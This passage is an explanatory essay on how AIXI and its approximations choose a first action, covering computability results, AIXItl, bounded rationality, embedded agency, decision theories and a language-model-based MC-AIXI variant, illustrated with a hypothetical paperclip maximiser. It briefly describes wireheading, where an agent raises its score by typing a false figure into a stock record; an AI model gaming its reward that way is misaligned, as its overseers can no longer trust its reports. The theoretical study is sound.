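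This argument shows that the program must fail at some step, which need not be the first. Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions can be applied to the first step. For any program $N$, one can design a prior that puts half its weight on a world where PRESS earns half the maximum reward for ever. In that world, BUILD earns the maximum for ever if $N$ eventually stops, and otherwise earns nothing. The prior also gives a weight of one eighth to an ordinary universal prior. If $N$ stops, BUILD gains ½ × (1 − ½) = ¼ from the designed world and loses at most ⅛ elsewhere, so it is the best first action by at least ⅛. If $N$ never stops, PRESS is best by at least ⅛.

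The agent's first action therefore shows whether $N$ stops. A program that could find the first action for every universal machine would solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do. Finding an action within, say, 1/9 of the best is also uncomputable, because the wrong action falls short of the best by more than that.

### Why ties are hard to detect

A program can approach the value of each first action from below. It runs all of AIXI's hypotheses in parallel, and whenever one finishes printing a sequence of observations and rewards, the program adds that hypothesis's weight to the sequence's probability. If the lifetime is fixed and no reward is negative, the estimates never fall, and they get arbitrarily close to the true values. But nobody knows how close they are at any moment, because a short hypothesis with a large weight might still finish later.

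If one action is better than the other, the estimates eventually separate, and a screen showing the current leader settles on the better one. But suppose PRESS and BUILD are both worth exactly 3 clips. PRESS might lead by 2.90 to 2.85, then BUILD by 2.96 to 2.93, then PRESS by 2.98 to 2.97, and so on for ever. Under the rule for ties, the agent should build, but the program can't distinguish a tie from a very small difference.

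A better guessing rule doesn't always help. Suppose PRESS makes one clip for certain, while BUILD starts one search from an endless list, choosing the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. Search number $i$ looks for two primes larger than $i$ that differ by two. The agent gets one clip if the search finds such a pair, but if there is none, the search never ends and the agent gets nothing.

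If there are infinitely many such pairs of primes, every search succeeds, so BUILD is also worth exactly one clip, and dictionary order makes it the first action. If there are only finitely many, some searches fail, and PRESS is better. After any amount of computing, only finitely many searches have succeeded, so BUILD's estimate is still below 1 in either case. A mathematical proof could settle this particular list, but Leike and Hutter use worlds of this kind to show that no guessing program ends up right for every list. (Their agent already knows which world it is in.)

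### Why an endless horizon makes it worse

With an endless horizon, Hutter's original definition of a plan's value created a second obstacle. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing observations. His definition takes the expected reward over histories that last at least $m$ steps, then lets $m$ grow without limit, so a clip made in the first step counts only if the history goes on for ever.

Hutter's definition can give the wrong first action even to an agent that knows its world. Suppose PRESS makes 100 clips and the observations then stop, while WAIT makes one clip and the observations continue for ever with no more clips. The definition gives PRESS a value of zero, so the agent waits.

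It also makes the value harder to approximate. As $m$ grows, an estimate can rise because more clips have been made, or fall because another hypothesis has stopped. To get the value right, a program would have to determine which hypotheses go on for ever, and that problem is on the third rung.

Leike and Hutter solve this by counting each clip when the agent makes it, weighted by the probability that the history gets that far. In the example, PRESS is then worth 100 clips. Looking further ahead can only add clips, so the estimates again only rise, provided rewards are never negative and discounting keeps the total finite.

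The table shows what this implies for each agent. The first row assumes a world that a computer can simulate and that never stops producing observations.

| Agent | Exactly the best action | An action within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows its world | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting clips as they are made | At most one rung above limit computable | Limit computable |
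| AIXI, original definition with an endless horizon | At most two rungs above limit computable | At most one rung above limit computable |

Leike and Hutter prove that, under the original definition, some universal machines put even the nearly best action beyond limit computability. They don't prove that ties push AIXI beyond it under the corrected definition, which is why the result above says "at most". *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) also leaves open how often the original AIXI faces ties. If it faced only finitely many, a program could in principle contain a list of the right choices, though nobody might know what they were.

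### Settling for nearly the best

An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best doesn't need to detect ties. One suitable rule is to leave the current guess on the screen unless another action's estimate leads by more than half the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1 clips, and PRESS and BUILD are both worth 3. Once both estimates are above 2.98, neither can lead by 0.05, so the screen never changes again. If BUILD were worth only 2.8, PRESS would eventually lead by more than 0.05 and stay on the screen.

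This is a weak guarantee for someone waiting for the first action, because the screen might show BUILD for a thousand years and then change to PRESS. Hutter had already pointed out in 2003 that a program could converge on AIXI's action, but that convergence would be extremely slow and we could never be sure it had happened.

Sometimes a computer can identify the better action before every hypothesis has finished running. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and the hypotheses that have finished carry 95% of the total weight. If they contribute 0.60 to the value of BUILD and 0.40 to the value of PRESS, the remaining 5% can raise PRESS to 0.45 at most, so BUILD is certainly better. But many hypotheses never finish running, so the unresolved weight may never become small enough for the computer to decide a close case.

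The margin also means that the agent's goal and beliefs alone may not determine its first action. In the uncertain three-step factory, if the agent thinks there is a 49% chance that BUILD works, PRESS is worth 3 clips and BUILD is worth 2.98. A margin of 0.1 allows either action, and the order in which the program happens to run the hypotheses can determine which one stays on the screen. Leike and Hutter let the margin shrink as the agent gets older, which improves its later choices but not its first.

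For general utility functions, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives conditions under which a program can approach the value of the best plan from below. The utility function must be continuous and never negative, and a program must be able to approach it from below. The agent must treat missing predictions as ignorance and assume the worst. A discounted count of recorded clips, with a limit on how many count in each step, meets these conditions. If the designer gives −1 for each step without a clip, and the agent treats missing predictions as death, the value may be impossible to approach from below.

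Counting clips that the agent never sees may also make utility harder to compute, because a program can approximate the denominator in Heinisch's formula only from below. As that approximation rises, the estimated utility can fall.

Wyeth and Hutter note that their result does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's. Estimates that approach the value of every plan from below still don't show when the leading plan will stop changing.

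### AIXItl: a search for proofs

AIXItl, which Yudkowsky used as an example in 2003, always produces a first action after a finite time if it has at least one candidate program to choose from. It searches for a reliable program to choose its actions instead of weighing every hypothesis itself. In each cycle, a candidate must output an action and an estimate of the reward its plan will earn. AIXItl limits each candidate's length to $l$ bits, its computation to $t$ steps per cycle, and the length of a proof to $l_P$.

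1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl goes through every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that prove, in a chosen formal system, that some candidate never claims more than the true expected reward under AIXI's prior.
2. It discards candidates longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs the remaining candidates for up to $t$ steps. Any that haven't finished get a claim of 0.
4. It takes the action of the candidate with the highest claim.

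Without the proofs, a bad program could win by claiming a million clips. Hutter shows that AIXItl's winning claim is always at least as high as that of any program that meets all three limits. But this doesn't mean that AIXItl outperforms every program of the same length and speed. A program might choose excellent actions but make only low claims for them, or its claims might be sound but have no short proof.

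AIXItl takes about $2^l \times t$ steps per cycle, and its search for proofs takes about $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$ steps. Suppose $l$ is 100 bits, which is about thirteen typed characters, and each candidate program gets one second. Running all the possible programs one after another would take about 4 × 10²² years per cycle. The search for proofs would usually take much longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. AIXItl has to finish this search before it can act, so its first action takes by far the most computation.

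AIXItl's limits can also change which action it takes. Suppose BUILD has a 45% chance of working in the three-step factory, so that PRESS is worth 3 clips and BUILD is worth 2.9. Suppose also that AIXItl has three candidates.

| Candidate's first action | Clips claimed | Steps needed | Length of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRESS | 2.5 | 1,000 | 900 bits |
| BUILD | 2.9 | 2 million | 1,200 bits |
| PRESS | 3.0 | 5 million | 2,000 bits |

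With a limit of 1 million steps, AIXItl presses. With 3 million steps and proofs of up to 1,500 bits, it builds. With 10 million steps and proofs of up to 2,500 bits, it presses. An observer who saw it build couldn't infer that BUILD was the best action, or even that a slightly faster AIXItl would also build.

The choice of formal system matters too. Leike constructs a universal machine that gives the same outputs as an ordinary one, but first spends some time looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If it found one, it would make every candidate claim twice the maximum possible reward. The search will never succeed if the axioms are consistent. But proving that a candidate never overstates its reward requires proving that the search never succeeds, which amounts to proving that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that if Peano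 arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. So if AIXItl uses those axioms, no candidate passes, however high the limits, and AIXItl has nothing to choose from. AIXI itself would be unaffected, because the two machines give the same outputs.

A stronger formal system would solve the problem for that machine, but someone could build a similar machine for which the stronger system would fail. Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's as the limits grew, but Leike states that it does not. According to Wyeth and Hutter, AIXItl's behaviour can converge to AIXI's if a program can approach the values from below and the proof system is strong enough.

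Leike recommends a simpler approach, which is to run the guessing program for AIXI for a fixed time and take its current guess. The guesses converge as the time limit grows, if the agent accepts a small margin of error, but the first action again depends on the time limit. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) offers another family of computable agents, which have no limit on program length and can use programming languages in which every program finishes. They are not guaranteed to start with the same action as AIXItl.

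### When to stop thinking

In Hutter's model, an agent can think for any length of time without penalty, because the environment waits for it to act. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a method that is secure only if nobody can factor a very large number. AIXI needs very little extra information to decrypt the message, since the public key already determines the factors and the time needed to find them doesn't count.

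A real machine that spends a day calculating loses a day of production. "Keep computing" is therefore an alternative to PRESS and BUILD. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and resources spent thinking.

In the earlier example of a two-day rebuild, an agent with ten days left got 1,000 clips by running the factory as usual and 1,200 by rebuilding. Now suppose there is only an even chance that the new design is sound and raises output from 100 to 150 clips a day. Otherwise, output goes back to 100. Rebuilding at once then makes an expected ½ × 1,200 + ½ × 800 = 1,000 clips, no more than running the factory as usual. The agent could instead stop the factory for $T$ days and calculate whether the design is sound, which would be worth

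$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 150\,(8-T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\,(10-T) = 1{,}100 - 125\,T.$$

If the calculation takes half a day, it is worth 1,037.5 clips, and the agent should think first. If it takes a full day, it is worth only 975, and the agent should act immediately. Thinking first and acting immediately are worth the same if the calculation takes 0.8 days.

But the agent needs time to work this out too. It should first have considered whether the comparison was worth making, and before that, whether that question was worth considering. If every calculation needs an earlier one to justify it, the agent can never begin. This is the classic regress problem for theories that require an agent to optimise its own deliberation.

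Herbert Simon replied that real decision-makers *satisfice* rather than optimise, which means they look through their options until they find one that is good enough. If a satisficer wants at least 950 clips and the first option it considers is running the factory, it will run the factory without ever considering the rebuild. This stops the regress, but the first action now depends on the threshold and the order of the options, and the agent is no longer a maximiser.

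Another reply is that the agent can reason about which computations to run and go no further. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with an estimated value. The agent estimates that value with a rule that takes little computation, such as assuming that it will act immediately after the next computation, and doesn't check whether the rule was worth using. It can then stop computing too early, for example when two computations would be useful together but neither would change its choice alone.

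Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the optimisation out of the agent. On their account, a *bounded optimal* agent runs the program that does best, on average, on a particular machine in a particular range of environments. The program follows its stopping rule without having to justify it. If only finitely many programs fit on the machine and each has a definite expected score, at least one of them is best, and its first output can count as the agent's first action. Someone still has to find that program, though, and the best program for a faster machine might run for longer before acting and start with a different action.

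## What changes when the agent is part of the world it acts on?

A paperclip maximiser made of real hardware would be an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the world it acts on, and that world could change or destroy it. AIXI's equation still gives such a machine a definite first action. But the equation assumes that nothing can interfere with the agent's later choices and that nobody has predicted them. If either assumption is false, that action may be a poor way to make paperclips. Designers who drop these assumptions must also specify what the agent believes about itself and what "if I take this action" means.

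### A player outside the game

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. In AIXI's equation, the actions are an input to every program. Even if a program simulates the whole factory, including a computer that runs something close to AIXI, the actions in the calculation come from outside the program, not from the simulated computer. The equation also assumes that the agent will pick the best action at every later step.

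*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what an agent loses when it is not separate from its environment. It no longer has a known function that maps its actions to results. Its model of the world has to fit inside the world. It also has to reason about itself as made of parts that could be modified and could work against one another.

### Would it drop an anvil on itself?

Critics of AIXI often say that a robot running it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. A paperclip maximiser could similarly damage its own computer while trying to make more paperclips.

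Suppose a heavy coil of wire hangs above the agent's computer. PRESS makes one clip from scraps. DROP releases the coil and makes no clips, but each later press makes two. With five steps, pressing throughout makes 5 clips. Dropping the coil first makes 8, or none if the coil crushes the computer. If the agent gives probability $p$ to losing control of the buttons after the fall, it expects $8(1-p)$ clips from dropping first, so DROP is the best first action if $p$ is below 3/8.

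AIXI can represent this danger. In some of its hypotheses the buttons do nothing after the coil falls, and in others the observations stop, which counts as no further reward. Martin and colleagues point out that an agent can reason effectively about death without an explicit concept of it. But $p$ depends on AIXI's prior and its history. A program in which the buttons always work is usually shorter than one that makes an exception for falling coils, so an AIXI with an empty history would probably drop the coil. If its prior instead made it expect harm from dropping the coil, it might keep that expectation, as with a dogmatic prior, because it would never drop the coil and find out.

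AIXI has no hypothesis in which something edits its own computation. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates this with an example suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make three clips by staying outside a radioactive storeroom, or go inside, where there is enough wire for ten. The radiation scrambles the agent's choices so badly that it makes only one clip per visit on average. AIXI goes in because it expects to make the right choices once it is there. It may still go in after seeing a log of failed visits. If the log records the actions the robot actually took, AIXI treats them as someone else's bad choices and still expects to choose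 well itself.

Wyeth and Hutter's remedy, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, recalculates at every step what the agent would have chosen in the past. The botched visits then look like the result of buttons malfunctioning in the storeroom, a pattern AIXI can learn.

An embedded agent also affects the world before its first action, because computing produces heat. Wyeth discusses a game in which a box gives an agent one prize if it asks, or all ten if it cracks the box open with a very long calculation. The box destroys its prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Wyeth doesn't think this game is a good objection to AIXI, since an approximation that controlled its own computations would learn how they affect the thermometer. But it would learn this too late to help with its first action. AIXItl has to finish an enormous search for proofs before it sends any signal, and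 by then the box could already have destroyed its prizes.

### Rewriting its own code

Critics devised another game to show what AIXItl loses by being unable to change its program. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's program plainly commit Rob to dropping its cargo on the next turn. A short program written by hand wins this game, but AIXItl never does, however often it plays, because it controls the signals it sends but not the registers that hold its program.

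An obvious remedy is to let AIXItl's output overwrite its source code. The critics objected that the modified agent would no longer be AIXItl. One reply was that it would still be AIXItl on its first step, because its code would not yet have been overwritten.

That reply is correct, and it makes the first action a special case, because the specification determines that action and possibly no other. But AIXItl still chooses it on the false assumption that it will also choose the later ones. Suppose that, in the three-step factory with a reliable BUILD, sending BUILD also damages the agent's code so that it sends BUILD for ever. If AIXItl's limits allow it to find the best plan, it expects to build once and then press twice. Its first action is definite, but the damaged agent then keeps sending BUILD and ends up with no clips.

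Another reply is to give AIXItl a backup. The robot runs each output as a complete program and, when the program stops, reloads AIXItl from the backup. AIXItl can then arrange the registers as Omega demands, and its first action is a whole program instead of a single signal. AIXItl still doesn't model the possibility of its own destruction, and anything that damages the backup would destroy it.

### Can pain or training protect it?

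Hutter has maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. One argument for this is that people used to believe in souls separate from their bodies, and they mostly got along fine. Defenders of AIXI add that designers can fit a robot with sensors that reduce its reward when its body is at risk. The agent could learn to avoid this "pain" long before it understood what the signals meant. Opponents answer that people who can't feel pain injure themselves terribly, and some die, so the human example may only show that pain protects people.

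Pain also changes a paperclip maximiser's goal, because the designer has to decide how many clips to deduct for it. If the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that the coil will crush its computer, it expects 7.2 clips from dropping the coil first and 5 from pressing throughout. A penalty for dropping the coil changes the first action only if it exceeds 2.2 clips and the agent knows about it in advance.

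Data from before the agent starts running could supply that knowledge. Engineers could show the agent what falling weights do to other robots, which might be enough to make it leave the coil alone. They could also tamper harmlessly with its processor and let it watch the results. A hardened AIXI could infer that physical events corrupt its actions and that a crushing blow might do so permanently, while ordinary AIXI would again interpret the corrupted actions only as somebody's bad choices.

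### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to put the agent into its world is to have its hypotheses predict its actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent *joint AIXI*. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that action. If hypothesis $i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and gives probability $\nu_i(a)$ to $a$ as the first action, its weight when the agent considers $a$ is

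$$w_i(a) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(a)}.$$

This can change the first action. Suppose the agent gives a 40% chance to BUILD working in the three-step factory. Ordinary AIXI then presses, as before, and expects 3 clips. Now suppose the same engineers designed the agent and the factory. Competent engineers make a BUILD button that works and an agent that starts with BUILD 80% of the time. Incompetent ones make a broken button and an agent that starts with BUILD 20% of the time. When joint AIXI considers BUILD, the chance that the button works rises to

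$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73.$$

Starting with BUILD is now worth about 3.45 clips, so joint AIXI builds.

Joint AIXI has trouble learning because its own actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for a simple world in which each reward copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI itself always assigns that run at least a fixed positive probability.

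The proof uses the worst possible actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever take them. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the predictions so they always add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic world. It is an open problem whether this works for worlds that involve chance. All these results concern the long run, so they don't determine what joint AIXI does first.

*Reflective AIXI* avoids the learning problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. It randomises some answers to avoid paradoxes. The agent's hypotheses can then include machines as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle. However, the agent still has unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation.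 The specification also gets longer, because many oracles would work and there is no standard choice.

*Self-AIXI* is uncertain about its own policy as well as its world, and it plans only one step ahead. But as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate, so it can't treat its own actions as evidence about the factory. In the example with the engineers, it would still give BUILD a 40% chance of working. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in making the agent part of its world. In their most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The agent also has no output channel, so it is hard to say what would count as its first action.

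Wyeth later combined several of these ideas in *self-reflective AIXI*, which uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and observations together. It plans only its next action, choosing the one for which it predicts the most future reward, and predicts its later actions. The robot at the disaster site could therefore learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms and stay out of them. When several actions are equally good, the agent chooses among them at random, so a tie no longer gives a definite first action.

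The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself. Wyeth's example is an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island but won't jump into the water, because after jumping it might choose to sink. The same can happen in the factory with a reliable BUILD. Suppose the agent predicts that in each of the last two steps it will press with probability $s$ and otherwise waste the step. It then expects $4s$ clips if it builds first and $1 + 2s$ if it presses first, so it builds only if $s$ is above 1/2. At $s = 0.4$ it presses, even if it would actually have pressed twice after building and made four clips.

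Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself would make nearly the best choices. According to a later note on the post, the theorem is "currently broken" because the agent may undervalue actions it wouldn't normally take. Wyeth doesn't think the theorem is true as stated. Self-reflective AIXI also has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't model a machine whose computing power is limited.

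### What does "if I take this action" mean?

This phrase causes no problem for AIXI, because a program can run on any input. It may cause one for an agent that predicts its own actions. If the agent read its own code and became certain that it would press, BUILD would have probability zero, and calculating the expected number of clips given BUILD would require dividing by zero. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) avoids this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a probability above zero.

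There are still two ways to do the calculation. Let $s$ be a fact that the action doesn't cause but may be evidence about, such as what someone has predicted. *Evidential decision theory* treats the action as evidence about $s$, while *causal decision theory* does not:

$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(s)\,u(s,a)$$

Everitt and colleagues compare them on Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about money that can be restated with paperclips. An open crate holds 1,000 clips, and a sealed crate holds either a million or none. The agent's first action is to take either the sealed crate alone or both crates. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already filled the sealed crate if it expected the agent to take only that crate, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the agent initially thinks the sealed crate is equally likely to be full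 or empty.

| First action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sealed crate | **990,000** | 500,000 |
| Take both crates | 11,000 | **501,000** |

The evidential agent takes one crate, because doing so is strong evidence that the crate is full. The causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already inside, and both crates together always hold 1,000 more clips than the sealed one. They choose differently even though they have the same goal and beliefs. The evidential agent would still take one crate with a much weaker predictor, as long as it was right more than 50.05% of the time. The two kinds of agent also disagree when each plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Causal agents defect, because each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does, while evidential agents cooperate.

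The causal and evidential agents can also choose differently before the prediction is made. Suppose each can give up 300,000 clips for a contract that fines it 2,000 clips if it takes both crates. The causal agent signs because the predictor will then expect it to take one crate, and it ends up with 700,000 clips. The evidential agent refuses because it expects to take one crate even without the contract.

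Philosophers haven't settled which theory is right. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. This favours evidential theory in Newcomb's problem but counts against it in their example of a parasite that makes people more likely to pet kittens. In a paperclip version of that example, half of all agents have a hidden fault that costs ten clips. Polishing the press gains one clip, and 80% of faulty agents polish it, compared with 20% of sound ones. Polishing doesn't cause the fault, so the causal agent polishes, expecting −4 clips rather than −5. The evidential agent treats polishing as evidence that it is faulty, so it expects −7 clips if it polishes and −2 if it doesn't. It therefore doesn't polish, and ends up with one clip fewer than if it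 had.

Even calling the agent "evidential" does not determine its first action. Suppose the agent can start by paying four clips to an engineer who will remove any fault, and that if it doesn't pay, it may get a chance to polish later. In Everitt and colleagues' version of this case, skipping the repair is worth about −4.3 if only the next action counts as evidence, so the agent pays. If the agent's whole plan counts as evidence, its intention never to polish is a sign that it has no fault. Skipping the repair is then worth about −3.5, so the agent doesn't pay.

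*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends evidential decision theory for embedded agents. An embedded agent's decision is an event in the world and evidence about the rest of it. Causal decision theory leaves out this evidence because it treats an action as an intervention from outside, and this makes predictions worse. The paper also proves that the evidential approach allows a new form of dogmatic belief, in which an agent treats departing from a policy as evidence in itself that it lives in a bad world.

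Under functional decision theory, a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its program at once. This requires working out what would have happened if a fixed program had given a different output, and nobody has yet defined that mathematically.

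## What do agents that can be built do when first switched on?

Hand-built approximations to AIXI start by acting almost at random, because they have not learned anything yet. An agent built around a language model, a system trained to predict text, starts with far more knowledge. Its first action depends on its training, its instructions and, to some extent, chance.

### An agent that learned Pac-Man

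*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first agent that approximates AIXI directly and runs on an ordinary computer. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the two parts of AIXI that are too demanding for any computer: the sum over all programs and the search through all possible futures.

Instead of programs, MC-AIXI-CTW uses small decision trees. Each tree predicts the next bit of the agent's observations and rewards from the last few bits of its history. One tree might ignore the history altogether, while another might keep separate tallies for what followed PRESS and what followed BUILD. If a tally contains $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the tree gives the next bit a probability of

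$$\frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}$$

of being a one. With no data, this is 1/2. If a one means that BUILD worked, the probability rises to 0.75 after one success and to 0.9 after four successes without a failure. A method called context tree weighting then averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth, and gives more weight to trees with short descriptions, much as AIXI does with programs. The number of trees is astronomical, but the method finds the exact average in time proportional to the depth.

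The agent searches by sampling possible futures. It simulates each one by picking an action, letting the predictor generate a result, and repeating this until it reaches its horizon. At a point it has simulated before, it first tries any untried actions in random order. After that, it favours actions that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. Beyond the points it has already simulated, it picks actions at random. When its time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average reward.

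Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games and a version of Pac-Man. The table shows how much experience and search time it used to play four of the small games at or near the best possible level.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds | 1.28 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds | 3.97 |
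| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | 5 million | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker uses only three cards, and the best possible average against the opponent in the test is 1/18, or about 0.056. In Extended Tiger, the agent sits facing two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a pot of gold. It can learn where the tiger is only by listening while seated, and it must stand up before it can open a door. The average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 with a simpler search that tried each possible next action and chose the rest at random.

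The Pac-Man game had about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent could sense only the walls beside it, whatever was in its direct line of sight, and a faint smell of food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The first action shows none of this skill. Suppose MC-AIXI-CTW runs the two-button factory, and two bits of each reward encode the number of clips, from 0 to 3. Before it has any data, the agent treats each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever button it presses, so it expects 1.5 clips from either PRESS or BUILD. The search still picks a button, but only because that button's random samples happened to have higher rewards.

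At the start, the agent usually chooses actions at random instead of following its search. To make it explore, Veness and colleagues set the initial probability of a random action between 0.9 and 0.9999, depending on the game. In Pac-Man, this probability took about 69,000 cycles to fall by half. They had to force the agent to explore because calculating the value of exploring, as AIXI does, would have taken far too much computation.

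To measure what the agent had learned, the researchers turned exploration off and let it play for 5,000 cycles. Its first action in such a test was no longer arbitrary, but in the cheese maze it came after 2,500 cycles of practice. The agent had the data from that practice before the test started, and that data largely determined its first action.

### Putting a language model inside

MC-AIXI-CTW could not run a real factory. Veness and colleagues thought it was unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because its context trees would need too much experience. But its search can work with other predictors. *Even better Open-source AIT Software* announces a package that runs MC-AIXI in a web browser and offers a choice of predictors, including a small language model.

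In July 2026 Wyeth and others announced AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI. A commenter suggested repeating the MC-AIXI work with a language model that proposes possible actions and writes programs to calculate the reward. AIXI Labs replied that it calls basically this idea MC-AIXI-LLM. The exchange gives only an outline. In the version below, the language model also predicts the results, and a person, rather than the model, writes the program that counts the clips.

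1. The operators write a description of the factory, the tools the agent can use and the number of days to plan for.
2. The language model proposes a few first actions, such as running the press or ordering a second one.
3. For each proposal, the language model writes several predictions of what will happen over the whole period, including what the agent will do later.
4. The counting program reads each prediction and returns a number of clips.
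5. The search averages these numbers, asks for more predictions about the most promising actions, and sends the action with the highest average.

Suppose the agent has ten days and a press that makes 100 clips a day. Running the press makes 1,000 clips for certain. Ordering a second press costs a day's production, so the agent ends up with 900 clips if the new press never arrives, and 1,300 if it does. The new press arrives in 30% of the futures the language model would write. Ordering is therefore worth

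0.3 × 1,300 + 0.7 × 900 = 1,020 clips,

and is the best first action according to the agent's own predictor. But if the search asks for only ten predictions, it will order the press only if the press arrives in at least three of them. There is a 38% chance that it arrives in fewer, in which case the agent runs the old press instead. With 1,000 predictions, it would almost never make this mistake.

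If the operators fixed the random numbers that the program uses, the program would have exactly one first action, which anyone could find by running it. That action would not necessarily be the best one, because different random numbers might produce a different action.

The design also makes it easier to count paperclips. AIXI's programs contain nothing labelled "paperclip", but a language model's predictions are in English, so a counting program can look for the word. Someone still has to decide whether a bent piece of wire counts. Wireheading can also recur, because a program that takes its count from the stock record would give a high score to typing a false figure into it. To prevent this, the programmer has to make the program count the clips on the factory floor, and the language model has to predict those separately from the record.

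The table shows who or what fills each gap in the specification.

| Part | MC-AIXI-CTW | Agent with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Programmers list two to nine per game | The language model proposes them, within the tools that operators provide |
| Observations | Programmers choose 1 to 18 bits | Operators choose which tools and records send back text |
| Prior | Programmers choose the trees and their weights | The developer chooses the training data and method |
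| Utility function | The designer of the game sets the rewards | The programmer writes the counting rule |
| Horizon | Programmers choose 2 to 12 steps | Operators choose the number of days |
| Data before the start | None, until practice begins | Operators supply the description of the factory |
| Ties and near-ties | Random sampling | Random sampling |

Agents that can be built differ from AIXI most in their prior. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources may be a practical remedy for AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal Turing machine. Two companies with different data could still supply the same factory with agents that take different first actions.

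An agent of this kind maximises only over the actions that its language model proposes, so its choice depends on the proposals as much as on the predictions. If the model never proposes ordering a second press, the agent can't choose that action, however many clips it would bring.

### Is a language model already an approximation to AIXI?

AIXI Labs makes the stronger claim that the "best known AIXI approximation is LLMs" (large language models). It also says in its announcement that it believes agents trained to pursue long-term rewards by reinforcement learning (adjusting a system so that it gets more reward) converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It admits that this belief needs a more rigorous basis, and is unsure how closely such agents would come to resemble AIXI.

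Genewein and colleagues argue for the resemblance in more detail. AIXI's preference for short programs amounts to compressing its history as far as possible. Developers train a language model to give high probability to the text that comes next, and a model that does this well can also compress text. With a large enough model and enough data, this training could in principle produce a predictor close to AIXI's. They also cite recent theoretical work in which the predictor does most of what AIXI's search does.

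They do not claim, however, that language models are AIXI. They say that following AIXI's recipe would mean adding explicit planning to the predictor, and that it is an open question how far today's agents do this. They say today's models are weak in practice at learning continually, handling very long texts and planning reliably. They also acknowledge that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

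In the longest objection in the discussion of AIXI Labs' announcement, a commenter accepts that theorists could define a series of agents that converge to something like AIXI. The commenter sees little reason to think that real AI development will follow that series, because AIXI solves a different problem. AIXI maximises its reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want. Developers therefore have an incentive to drop any training method that produces systems which ignore what the signal was meant to convey. The commenter says developers have settled on training with text followed by reinforcement learning on short, separate tasks because this solves the signalling problem fairly well.

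This objection is strong against the prediction that AI development leads to AIXI, but weaker against MC-AIXI-LLM, whose designers would add the maximising themselves. In that design, the language model approximates AIXI's beliefs, the counting program sets the goal, and the search chooses the action. A language model on its own has no part that compares expected numbers of paperclips, unless training has produced one.

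Another commenter proposed treating each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, and thought that language models then look increasingly like AIXI. But the commenter was unsure how to get from these actions to the ones people care about. The first token, like the letter O typed by the agent at the text terminal, might only begin a sentence of reasoning about what to do.

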